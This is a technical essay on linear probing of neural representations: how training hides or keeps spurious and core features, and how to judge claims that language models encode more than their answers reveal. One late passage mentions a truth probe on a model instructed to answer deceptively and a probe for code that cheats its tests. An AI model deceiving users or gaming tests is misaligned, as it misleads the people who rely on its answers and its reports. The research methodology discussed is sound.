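Training can make a feature harder to read even if that feature predicts the label perfectly. When shape and colour always went together, either one predicted the label. After training, probes on AlexNet could read colour almost perfectly, but shape was less readable in two layers than before training. When shape and texture always went together, shape became more readable than texture. In both pairs, the feature that was more readable after training was also the easier one to read from the untrained network,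 and the order was the same in ResNet-50. Two pairs are not much evidence for a general rule, but probing a network before training takes little compute and may show which of two features it will come to encode.

Hermann and Lampinen found that when a feature was partly correlated with the label, training usually left it as readable as in the untrained network or made it less readable. The effect was about the same at most correlation strengths, and the feature became slightly more readable only at the strongest partial correlation they tried. They had expected such features to become more readable as the correlation grew.

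### A feature that is readable only while in use

The same paper has an experiment in which encoding and reliance nearly coincide. The inputs were 32-bit strings. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can read. The other half contained a hard one, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one of the bits doesn't help predict the XOR.

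Hermann and Lampinen trained a small five-layer network on 256 examples that had an easy feature and a hard feature. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy feature did, from 50% to 100%. They measured the network's reliance on each feature by testing it on data where the other feature was uninformative.

When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the network relied on the hard one. Once the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on it, even though the hard feature still predicted the label better. Probes on the last hidden layer could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it.

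Probes with 64 hidden units, fitted on 2,048 examples to test whether the hard feature was still there in a nonlinear form, did only slightly better than linear ones. Probes could still read single bits from either half of the string with about 80% accuracy, even when that half was useless for the task, but this doesn't help much with computing the XOR of two bits. If a probe reads each bit correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the XOR right only when both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time.

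Probing error also depends on when in training the researcher measures it. In one set of runs, the easy feature matched the label 65% of the time. Before training, a probe could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but could not read the hard one at all. The network learned the easy feature first. As it learned the hard one, the probe's accuracy on the easy feature fell but stayed above chance.

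These networks were tiny and trained on 256 examples, so the hard feature may have been missing only because there was too little data to learn it alongside the easy one. Later work removed the data limit.

### How an easy feature slows a hard one

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained a two-layer network on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. In one task, each feature was the product of several inputs of +1 or −1. The core feature, which always matched the label, was the product of ten inputs, and the spurious feature was the product of four.

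With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature, even when the spurious feature agreed with it in 99% of examples. But the spurious feature delayed this learning, generally by more when it was simpler or more strongly correlated. With limited data, the delay led to worse final performance.

They also calculated the size of the delay under simplifying assumptions. Suppose the two features agree in a share p of the examples, and the network has so far learned only the spurious one. Its best prediction gives probability p to the label that matches the spurious feature. The probability it gives to the wrong label is then 1 − p when the features agree and p when they disagree, which averages 2p(1 − p). Before training, this probability was 1/2, so the training signal for the core feature has shrunk to 4p(1 − p) times its original size.

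| Share of examples where the features agree | Remaining training signal for the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a stronger result for a full training run. In their setup, the label is the XOR of two inputs, a third input is a shortcut that usually agrees with the label, and the remaining inputs are noise. A two-layer network trains on fresh batches by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

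Training goes through three phases:

1. In each hidden unit, the weight on the shortcut quickly takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but with d inputs the shortcut has a head start of very roughly a factor of √d.
3. The network becomes so confident on the usual examples that they provide almost no training signal, and the XOR weights nearly stop growing.

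By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on the rest. The same amount of training would be enough to learn the XOR if there were no shortcut.

The proof covers only nearly perfect shortcuts, because it assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated fixed shares of exceptions with 100 inputs. When exceptions were common enough, the shortcut weights grew, overshot and then shrank, and some hidden units learned the XOR about 500 steps into training.

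For an idealised network with one hidden unit, they also derived how long the XOR takes to overtake the shortcut. If q is the share of exceptions, w₀ is the starting weight on the XOR and g = ln((1 − q)/q), then

time = ln(√g / w₀) / (2q(1 − q)g)

With w₀ = 0.01, this gives about 13 units of time when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 59 when 1% are. The formula is less reliable when the shortcut is already weak. It gives 21 units for 40% exceptions, which implies that weakening the shortcut further would delay the XOR, because the idealisation ties the unit's output weight to its shortcut weight and so a weaker shortcut slows everything else in the unit too.

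The proof and the simulations suggest when to expect a high probing error, though neither measures one. If the shortcut is nearly perfect, the XOR weights end up not much above their random starting values, so a new head would recover the XOR little better than it could from an untrained network. If exceptions are common enough, the XOR gets its own hidden units, which last-layer retraining needs so that the new head can give them more weight.

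With real images, the core feature is usually only partly readable after training. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) discusses results on stacked images in which a digit agrees with the picture of interest 99% of the time. When that picture was an item of clothing, a new head fitted on balanced data reached 94%, compared with 97% for a network trained on balanced data from the start. When it was a photograph, the figures were 81% and 90%. The new head recovered most of the core feature, but training had left part of it out of the representation or in a form that a linear head couldn't read.

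### Features that outlast their usefulness

Learning the core feature doesn't necessarily make the network forget the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues kept training after the core feature was well established. When the two features agreed in most examples, a new head could still read the spurious feature, even when training included a penalty on large weights. When they agreed in only about 60% of examples, the spurious feature gradually faded.

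To explain this, they describe a trained network by two numbers. γ_c is how far the core feature moves the score towards its own label, and γ_s is the same for the spurious feature. If the features agree in a share p of the examples, the average loss is

−p ln σ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − p) ln σ(γ_c − γ_s)

For p = 0.9 and a network that hasn't learned the core feature (γ_c = 0), the loss is lowest at γ_s = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls. Qiu and colleagues write that it falls to zero as γ_c goes to infinity, but their formula gives a limit of half the starting value, about 1.1. A small contribution from the spurious feature still reduces the average loss, because it lowers the loss on 90% of the examples and raises it on only 10%. For p = 0.6, the best γ_s starts at 0.4 and falls towards 0.2, which fits the fading they observed.

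In these artificial tasks, separate groups of hidden units learned the two features. Last-layer retraining worked mainly by lowering the head's weights on the spurious group. A probe will therefore decode the spurious feature as easily after retraining as before. A low probing error for the background in a Waterbirds classifier whose last layer has been retrained is not evidence that the retraining failed.

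Units are harder to assign to features in image networks. Qiu and colleagues fitted one new head for the core feature and another for the spurious one, and found that few units had large weights in both. This suggests some separation of the two features across units, but the penalty in last-layer retraining may exaggerate it by setting many weights to zero.

A feature can also weaken without any training aimed at it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Training only the outputs for other features weakened the target feature's contribution, but more flexible predictors could still detect traces of the feature.

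Different probes can also give different results about how a representation changes during training. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) compared trained linear probes with fixed random projections of the same representations. As training progressed, the trained probes' ability to recover information sometimes changed differently from the information's accessibility to the fixed projections. A falling probing error therefore shows that a fitted probe can recover the feature more accurately, but a less adaptable method applied to the same activations might not improve.

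### When two features share one number

A new head can only reweight features that the representation keeps separate. In the toy representation (b + 0.1c, b − 0.1c), where b is the background and c is the bird, a linear probe can recover c by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. If the representation were the single number b + 0.1c, a linear probe could only apply a threshold, and the best threshold would misclassify c 25% of the time.

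Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse how training produces such mixtures. Their network has two linear layers and predicts a number y. The first layer is the representation, which is much narrower than the input, and the second is the head. The data work as follows:

- The core inputs determine a signal s, and y = s + ε_core, where the noise ε_core has standard deviation η_core.
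- In training, the spurious input is y + ε_spu, where the noise has standard deviation η_spu.
- In testing, the spurious input is only ε_spu, so it is useless.

Suppose the trained network puts a weight α on the signal and 1 − α on the spurious input. Its training error is then (1 − α)ε_spu − αε_core, and the average square of this is α²η_core² + (1 − α)²η_spu². The weight that makes it smallest is

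α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

The network therefore relies more on whichever feature is less noisy. If η_core = 0.1 and η_spu = 0.5, α is 0.25/0.26 = 0.96. If we swap the two values, α is 0.01/0.26 = 0.04.

Now freeze the representation and fit a new head on the test distribution. The lowest possible loss is η_core²/2, since nobody can predict the noise in y. Ye and colleagues prove two theorems about how close the new head can get:

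- If η_core < η_spu, its loss is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the optimum, plus a term that shrinks towards zero with longer training.
- If η_core > η_spu, its loss after unlimited training is at least 1 + M × η_core²/(2η_spu²) times the optimum. M is never more than 1, and it is small if the core inputs vary little in some direction or the representation responds weakly to them.

With noises of 0.1 and 0.5, the first theorem gives a limit of 1 + 0.01/0.25 = 1.04 times the optimum. With the noises swapped and M = 1, the second theorem gives a lower bound of 1 + 0.25/0.02 = 13.5 times the optimum.

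The reason is easiest to see when the representation is a single number. On test data, that number is proportional to αs + (1 − α)ε_spu. To recover s, the new head has to divide by α, which leaves the noise multiplied by (1 − α)/α. In the first case this factor is 0.04, so the noise shrinks from 0.5 to 0.02. In the swapped case it is 25, so the noise grows from 0.1 to 2.5.

If s has a standard deviation of 1, noise of 2.5 is much larger than the signal. The best new head scales the number up only part of the way and explains about 11% of the variance in y, compared with 80% for a head that could read s directly. Its loss is 4.4 times the optimum, and it can't go much higher because the head could always predict the mean instead. When s has a standard deviation of 2.5, the loss reaches 13.5 times the optimum.

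More coordinates would help if they mixed the features in different proportions, as in the toy representation, without adding much irrelevant variation. The narrow representation in the theorem's setting has too few such coordinates. Ye and colleagues also assume unlimited training data and a linear network, so the exact factors won't apply to image classifiers.

But the general pattern might carry over. To test this, they flipped some of the training labels, which made the core feature a less reliable guide to the label. They fitted new heads to an ImageNet-pretrained network before and after training and compared them, scoring every head against the correct labels.

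| Dataset | Flipped labels | Effect of training on the new head's worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0% | +1.8 points |
| Waterbirds | 10% | −5.5 points |
| CelebA | 0% | +2.5 points |
| CelebA | 10% | +0.5 points |

On Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of training images. Training already did more harm than good when 6% of the labels were wrong, close to the theoretical turning point.

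Wrong labels could also damage a representation by making the network memorise individual images, whether or not there is a spurious feature. The Dominoes experiment helps separate these explanations because Ye and colleagues also varied the noise in the digit. For a given share of wrong labels on the main picture, training helped less when the digit was the more reliable guide, which memorisation alone wouldn't explain. The effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

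One remedy is to freeze the main directions of variation in the pretrained representation as a quarter of the new representation, and train the rest as usual. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, this raised the new head's worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 92.4%. But a representation of only frozen directions reached 93.1%, so with labels that noisy it was slightly better not to train the representation at all.

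### Similar test errors, different probing errors

Two networks can perform about equally well on a task but encode its features differently. Springer and colleagues compared SGD with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method from 2020. SAM takes a step of fixed length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

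The table shows errors averaged over four runs. For each dataset, the easy feature is the one with the lower probing error after SGD.

| Dataset | Measurement | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Test error | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| | Easy feature (hair colour) | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| | Hard feature (gender) | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Test error | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| | Easy feature (bird) | 11.7% | 7.8% |
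| | Hard feature | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digit with a photograph | Test error | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | Easy feature (digit) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Hard feature (photograph) | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Digit with clothing | Test error | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| | Easy feature (digit) | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| | Hard feature (clothing) | 11.6% | 10.5% |

On CelebA, the probing error for gender fell by 5.8 points while the test error fell by only 0.4. The test error alone gave little reason to prefer one network over the other. The test data had the same correlation between features as the training data, so a network could do well on them without encoding both features well.

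The spurious feature can be harder to read than the core one, as gender was on CelebA and background was on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result contradicts the usual description of backgrounds as the easier shortcut, perhaps because the network was pretrained on ImageNet.

Springer and colleagues argue that SAM balances the learning of different features. The table clearly supports a weaker claim, that SAM improves the representation. On Waterbirds and on the clothing images, the easy feature improved by more points than the hard one, whereas we would expect the opposite if SAM mainly helped the hard feature catch up. With only four runs each, the hard feature's improvements there could also be due to chance. The improvements on CelebA and on the photographs are much larger than the variation between runs. SAM also had a small advantage in tuning, since the researchers tried several values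 of ρ at each learning rate.

They used a toy problem to look for the cause. Each input had four coordinates. The first two contained an easy feature, which a straight line can separate, and the other two contained a hard one, two intertwined spirals. Either feature was enough to predict the label. The network computed one number from each feature, Φ_easy and Φ_hard, and the head added them with weights v_easy and v_hard. They could therefore measure the probing error for the spirals directly from Φ_hard, without fitting a probe.

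A model trained with SGD learned the labels perfectly but represented the spirals poorly. A model trained with a simplified version of SAM, which takes the uphill step only in the head's weights, learned both features, and its probing error for the spirals fell as ρ, the size of that step, increased.

One example shows both proposed mechanisms. Suppose the label is +1, both head weights are 1, Φ_easy = 3 and Φ_hard = −1. The easy feature favors the correct label and the hard feature favors the wrong one, but the score is 2, so the classifier labels the example correctly. With ρ = 0.5, the uphill step lowers v_easy to 0.53 and raises v_hard to 1.16.

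| | SGD | Simplified SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0.42 |
| Probability given to the wrong label | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Training signal for the easy feature | 0.12 × 1 = 0.12 | 0.40 × 0.53 = 0.21 |
| Training signal for the hard feature | 0.12 × 1 = 0.12 | 0.40 × 1.16 = 0.46 |

The first mechanism gives an example more weight, because the classifier is less confident after the uphill step. The network can therefore still learn the hard feature from examples it already classifies correctly using the easy one. The second mechanism shifts the head's weights from the easy feature to the hard one, which acts like a higher learning rate for the hard feature. Adding each effect to SGD separately reduced the probing error for the spirals, and adding both matched the simplified SAM.

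There is less evidence for these mechanisms in real networks. On CelebA and Waterbirds, SAM did spread the weight more evenly over the examples and gave more weight to those that a probe for the hard feature fitted poorly. Springer and colleagues couldn't check the second mechanism there, because a real network doesn't store each feature in its own coordinate.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a newer method that also suppresses what the network has already learned. It removes the top singular vectors, the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly, from the gradient updates. In a test with an extremely simple competing feature, this was enough for the network to learn more complex features.

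## Judging claims that a language model encodes more than its answers show

A language model also has a head, which scores each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the final hidden state (the representation at the end of the prompt) by that token's weights. The token with the highest score is the model's predicted next token. During training, the representation can encode a feature before the head learns to use it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B. After "The keys to the cabinet", the checkpoint scores "is" higher than "are", but the head from the end of training scores "are" higher when applied to the same hidden state.

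A hidden state can contain an answer that the model doesn't give, but researchers often claim this on weak evidence. They train a probe to predict the correct answers, find that it is right more often than the model, and conclude that the model encodes more than its answers show. Here the model's answer corresponds to the classifier's decision, and the probe may have learned something unrelated to that answer.

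### A probe at 99% and answers at 50%

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked language models yes/no questions about cause and effect. Some prompts described a world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang fitted a linear probe to hidden states from ordinary questions and tested it on 80 questions about such worlds, where a probe that had only learned common sense would fail.

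They say that a hidden state encodes the answer if three conditions hold:

1. The probe recovers the answer that the evidence in the prompt supports.
2. When a small change to the prompt reverses the correct answer, the same probe gives the opposite answer.
3. Two controls score at chance on both of these tests. One repeats the whole procedure on questions about made-up words, and the other uses random directions.

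The second condition detects probes that respond to wording the two prompts share, and the third detects a procedure that would find a "causal direction" in almost anything.

The gap is Δ = probe accuracy − output accuracy, or equivalently the error of the model's answers minus the probing error. Across nine models it ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. The table shows six of them:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Output accuracy | Δ | Share of "Yes" answers |
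|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 0.52 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 0.49 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.4% | 52.5% | 0.47 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.4% | 48.7% | 0.51 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 50.0% | 0.50 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 97.5% | 47.5% | 0.50 | 100% |

The last column suggests that some models answered "Yes" whatever the question, not that they fell back on common sense, which is Ding and Zhang's explanation for the wrong answers. "Yes" was correct for 47.5% of the questions, so a model that always said "Yes" would score 47.5%, as two of these models did. A model that followed common sense would score close to 0% on questions chosen to contradict it. Qwen2.5-7B also did little better on the ordinary questions (54%) than on the contradictory ones (50%).

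The probe results also have problems. Random directions scored between 55% and 66%, so the third condition doesn't strictly hold, although the real probe scored much higher. A probe fitted on one phrasing of the questions and tested on another was right only 67% of the time on average, and sometimes did no better than chance. Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that the probe's label partly coincides with the format of the question.

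The claim therefore rests on a stricter set of questions, which separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In the main version of that test, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own answers were both right every time, so the best-controlled questions show no gap between what the model encodes and what it answers.

They also tried to correct the model's answers by changing its hidden state. For 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, they replaced the hidden state at the last token of the last layer with one from an ordinary question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 for randomly chosen states. But nothing after that point depends on the original question, so the model was giving the other question's answer. The experiment therefore can't show what the original hidden state contained.

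Changing the answer format is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% when it had to choose between "c causes e" as option A and "e causes c" as option B, which suggests that the information can reach the output. But option A was always correct, so a preference for A could also explain the score. The model doesn't choose A in every format, since it scored below 40% when A meant "Yes" and was again correct. Shuffling the options would still have been a better check.

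### A misplaced threshold

A model that always outputs "Yes" may still score "Yes" higher relative to "No" when "Yes" is correct. Suppose the margin, the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No", averages 4 when the correct answer is "Yes" and 2 when it is "No", with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The model outputs "Yes" whenever the margin is above zero, so it nearly always outputs "Yes" and is right about 51% of the time. Moving the threshold to 3 raises its accuracy to 84% without a probe.

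In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found this pattern in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They asked it whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "Yes" every time. They compared its answers with its margins and with a linear probe, which they always tested on a logical structure absent from the probe's training data.

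| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the smallest model, fitting one number recovered most of the information missing from the answers. Showing it four worked examples had almost the same effect (81.4%). The examples shifted the margins so that some were above zero and some below, but mostly kept their order, so they probably didn't teach the model much logic. In the 8B model, the problem was instead that 113 answers contained neither "Yes" nor "No".

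Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance. If the margin ranks the cases well, the threshold is wrong. If the margin is near chance but a probe does well, the hidden state contains information that the head doesn't use. If both are near chance, there is nothing for a linear probe to find. Only the second case supports a claim of hidden knowledge, and here the probe's lead over the margin was 0.076 in the smallest model and about 0.01 in the other two.

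*Causal Tongue-Tie* compares the probe with yes/no decisions, so it can't distinguish the first case from the second. Ding and Zhang also applied the model's own head to earlier layers, where it got at most 58% right. But they used the same threshold of zero, so a constant bias toward "Yes" could hide a good ranking there too.

*Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal activations ranks answers more accurately than any function of its token probabilities. In three language models, a classifier on the activations beat every probability-based method tried, with an average relative gap of 40%. A bad threshold can't explain the gap, because ranking doesn't use a threshold. The classifier could still have learned something that the model doesn't treat as the answer.

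### A probe for wrong steps

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished these corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997, depending on the model. Six measures of uncertainty calculated from the model's token probabilities did much worse, with the best scoring between 0.57 and 0.69.

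The probe might have recognised how the errors were made. There were five types of error: adding one to the correct number, using the wrong operation, using the wrong unit, multiplying by ten, and using the wrong percentage (such as 80% instead of 20%). Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four types and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each type. A probe that had memorised what each type looks like would fail on the one left out. The lowest score was 0.916, for numbers that were off by one, and wrong units and factors of ten scored 1.00 in every model.

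This rules out cues specific to one type of error, but not cues that several types share. A probe trained on the average of the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, scored about 0.91. Much of the signal must therefore come from which tokens the prompt contains.

Goel and colleagues are reassured by the last token, where the probe scores exactly 0.5 before the first layer and about 0.9 after it. But if every prompt ends in the same token, that token's embedding can't distinguish the prompts. The first layer is the first place where information from other tokens can reach the last one, so we would expect the same jump if that layer only collected the surface cues. Giving the embedding-only probe the same test with missing error types would show how much the deeper layers add.

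The dissociation in the title is a difference between two AUROCs. Among corrupted problems, the probe's score didn't predict which final answers the corruption would spoil (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). But Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect corruption, and one trained to predict spoiled answers might have done better. The estimates are also uncertain because an answer counted as spoiled only if the model got the clean version right, which it did for 23–31% of problems.

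Goel and colleagues also barely tested whether the models could report what the probe detected. They looked for hedging, which was absent from the standard models' answers, and asked for a confidence score, but neither is the same as asking whether the earlier step was wrong. A fair comparison has to test the probe and the model on the same question.

### What the probe may have learned instead

Labelled examples can teach a probe a task that the model was never taught. In *Structured but Silent*, a probe classified the capabilities a query requires correctly on all three axes 94% of the time, while the model's own answers were fully correct 68% of the time. The probe learned the classification scheme from a labelled training set, whereas the model had four examples in its prompt, so some of the 26-point gap may be due to how each was taught the task.

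A probe may also rely on a cue that correlates with whether the model's answer is correct. Suppose a benchmark mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training. The model gets most of the older questions right and the newer ones wrong, so a probe for correctness could succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a remedy, which is to add obscure older questions that the model gets wrong and test the probe only on older questions.

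Even very simple text-only baselines, like those in the section on probes that read a different feature, can expose such cues. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a simple rule based on length beat two hidden-state probes in all 20 runs. The strength of the baseline also matters. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted from the first 48 tokens whether an answer would be correct. On answers that hadn't yet reached a conclusion, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier using weighted word counts. A fine-tuned language model made better predictions from the same text than the word-count classifier did, and across questions the probe did not beat every text-only baseline.

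Removing the evidence from the prompt is a more targeted control. When Villuri and colleagues deleted the premises and left only the conclusion, a probe still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Many invalid conclusions must have sounded wrong on their own. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. In those cases, the hidden state did depend on the reasoning task.

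They also built a task without such cues. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, and a probe that saw only the claimed position scored exactly 0.5. With paths of four to six moves, which the model couldn't follow, the full probe scored 0.58, so even with 1,600 training examples it couldn't learn to solve the task itself. With two or three moves, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin scored 0.59. That gap is better evidence of unexpressed information than a much larger gap on questions with cues.

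Withholding the correct answers is another way to keep a probe from learning the task. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts a police technique that checks whether a suspect shows signs of recognizing the true detail of a crime among false ones. The method contrasts the model's activations for one answer option with those for the others, without any truth labels. Shifting the activations along the resulting direction changed the model's answer, while a matched control shift did not. However, methods without labels may find whatever feature is most prominent rather than what the model takes to be true.

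### Reading use from a probe's weights

If a probe does read something the model uses, its weights might seem to show what that is. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on the truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that came up in the section on comparing the two measurements. Their sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations h as a sum of dictionary directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that is usually zero. The probe's score is then approximately

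w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

A feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by its alignment with the probe's weights. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 4 contributes 1.2. Ranking features by alignment alone would place the first above the second, even though it contributes less.

As reported earlier, removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer flipped more answers than removing features that ranked high only for the probe. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. So we may learn mostly about the probe by studying the features with the largest weights.

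Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model does use it. A researcher can establish this and still be wrong about which parts of the direction carry the effect. The probe's weights may also be unstable. When Tiwari and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic probe with different penalties, its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but only about 4 of its top 30 features with the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 with no penalty.

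The model was instructed to answer deceptively, and 40% of its answers were factually correct. Removing the shared features lowered this to 33%, so the flipped answers don't reveal a truth the model was hiding. Of 90 flips, 86 went from "True" to "False". The model had originally answered "True" to 89% of statements, so most flips would have gone that way even if both answers flipped at the same rate, but "True" answers flipped more often (12% against 4%). The shared features may partly encode a tendency to say "True".

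These results come from one main probe, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. A second probe, for code that cheats on its tests, failed an earlier check because the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the signal the probe used. Removing features then changed the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but barely changed them on the real activations. Anyone who splits a probe into such features needs to check first that the reconstruction preserves the signal the probe uses.

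### Decodable, available and known

A probe is enough to test whether information is decodable. Information is available to the model if its later computation can use it, and testing that takes an experiment on the model. For instance, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copied hidden states from step-by-step reasoning into runs where the model had to answer at once. On average, 17% of the states produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The later layers could evidently use what those states contained. The states that failed may contain the same information in a form, or at a position, that the later layers can't use.

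During training, a probe can decode information well before the model's head can use it. *Learning to Read Out* (He et al.) followed Pythia-6.9B through training and tested whether it chose a verb that agreed with its subject. The paper calls information "available" when a probe can decode it, which is a weaker sense than the one used here. By step 512, a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly, while the model's own head was still at chance. Heads from other intermediate checkpoints were also at chance when applied to the same hidden states. Probes on the prompt's tokens and on random features stayed near chance, which is evidence against the successful probe relying on a surface cue.

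They then trained small models that differed in how fast the head learned. The faster it learned, the sooner a similar gap closed. This is good evidence that a slow head contributes to such gaps early in training, though each setting was run only once, on a model with 31 million parameters.

Knowledge requires more than having information available in a representation. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes knowledge as belief that is true and especially well supported, and asks whether language models have internal states that count as beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that such a state should meet four requirements: accuracy, coherence (a statement and its negation shouldn't both be probable), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, and neither is coherence, since many structures in a large network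 would pass a coherence test by chance.

A probe's score measures only accuracy. The probe in *Causal Tongue-Tie* does badly on a criterion close to uniformity, because a direction that works for one phrasing of a causal question often fails for another. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* offers little evidence that the model uses what its probe detects. When the model redid the corrupted step, the probe's alarm rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but the final answers did not improve.
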